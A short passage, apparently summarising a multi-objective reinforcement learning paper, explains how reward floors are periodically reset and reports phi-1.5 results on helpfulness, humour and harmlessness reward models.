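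Suitable floors are hard to know in advance, so the practical version updates them at regular intervals, setting each to a fraction of the level an earlier policy reached. At each update, it also replaces the reference policy with that earlier policy. If the fraction is 0.9 and the policy only just meets the floor each time, a floor of 0.5 falls to about 0.30 after five updates. A developer who needs a guaranteed minimum should therefore keep the floor fixed.

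The language-model experiments used phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters. On Anthropic's data, the method scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness on normalised reward models. Its lowest score was higher than any other method's. The next best lowest score was 0.07, from Rewards-in-Context, which puts the desired reward levels in the prompt. This ranking again depends on the reward models' zero points.
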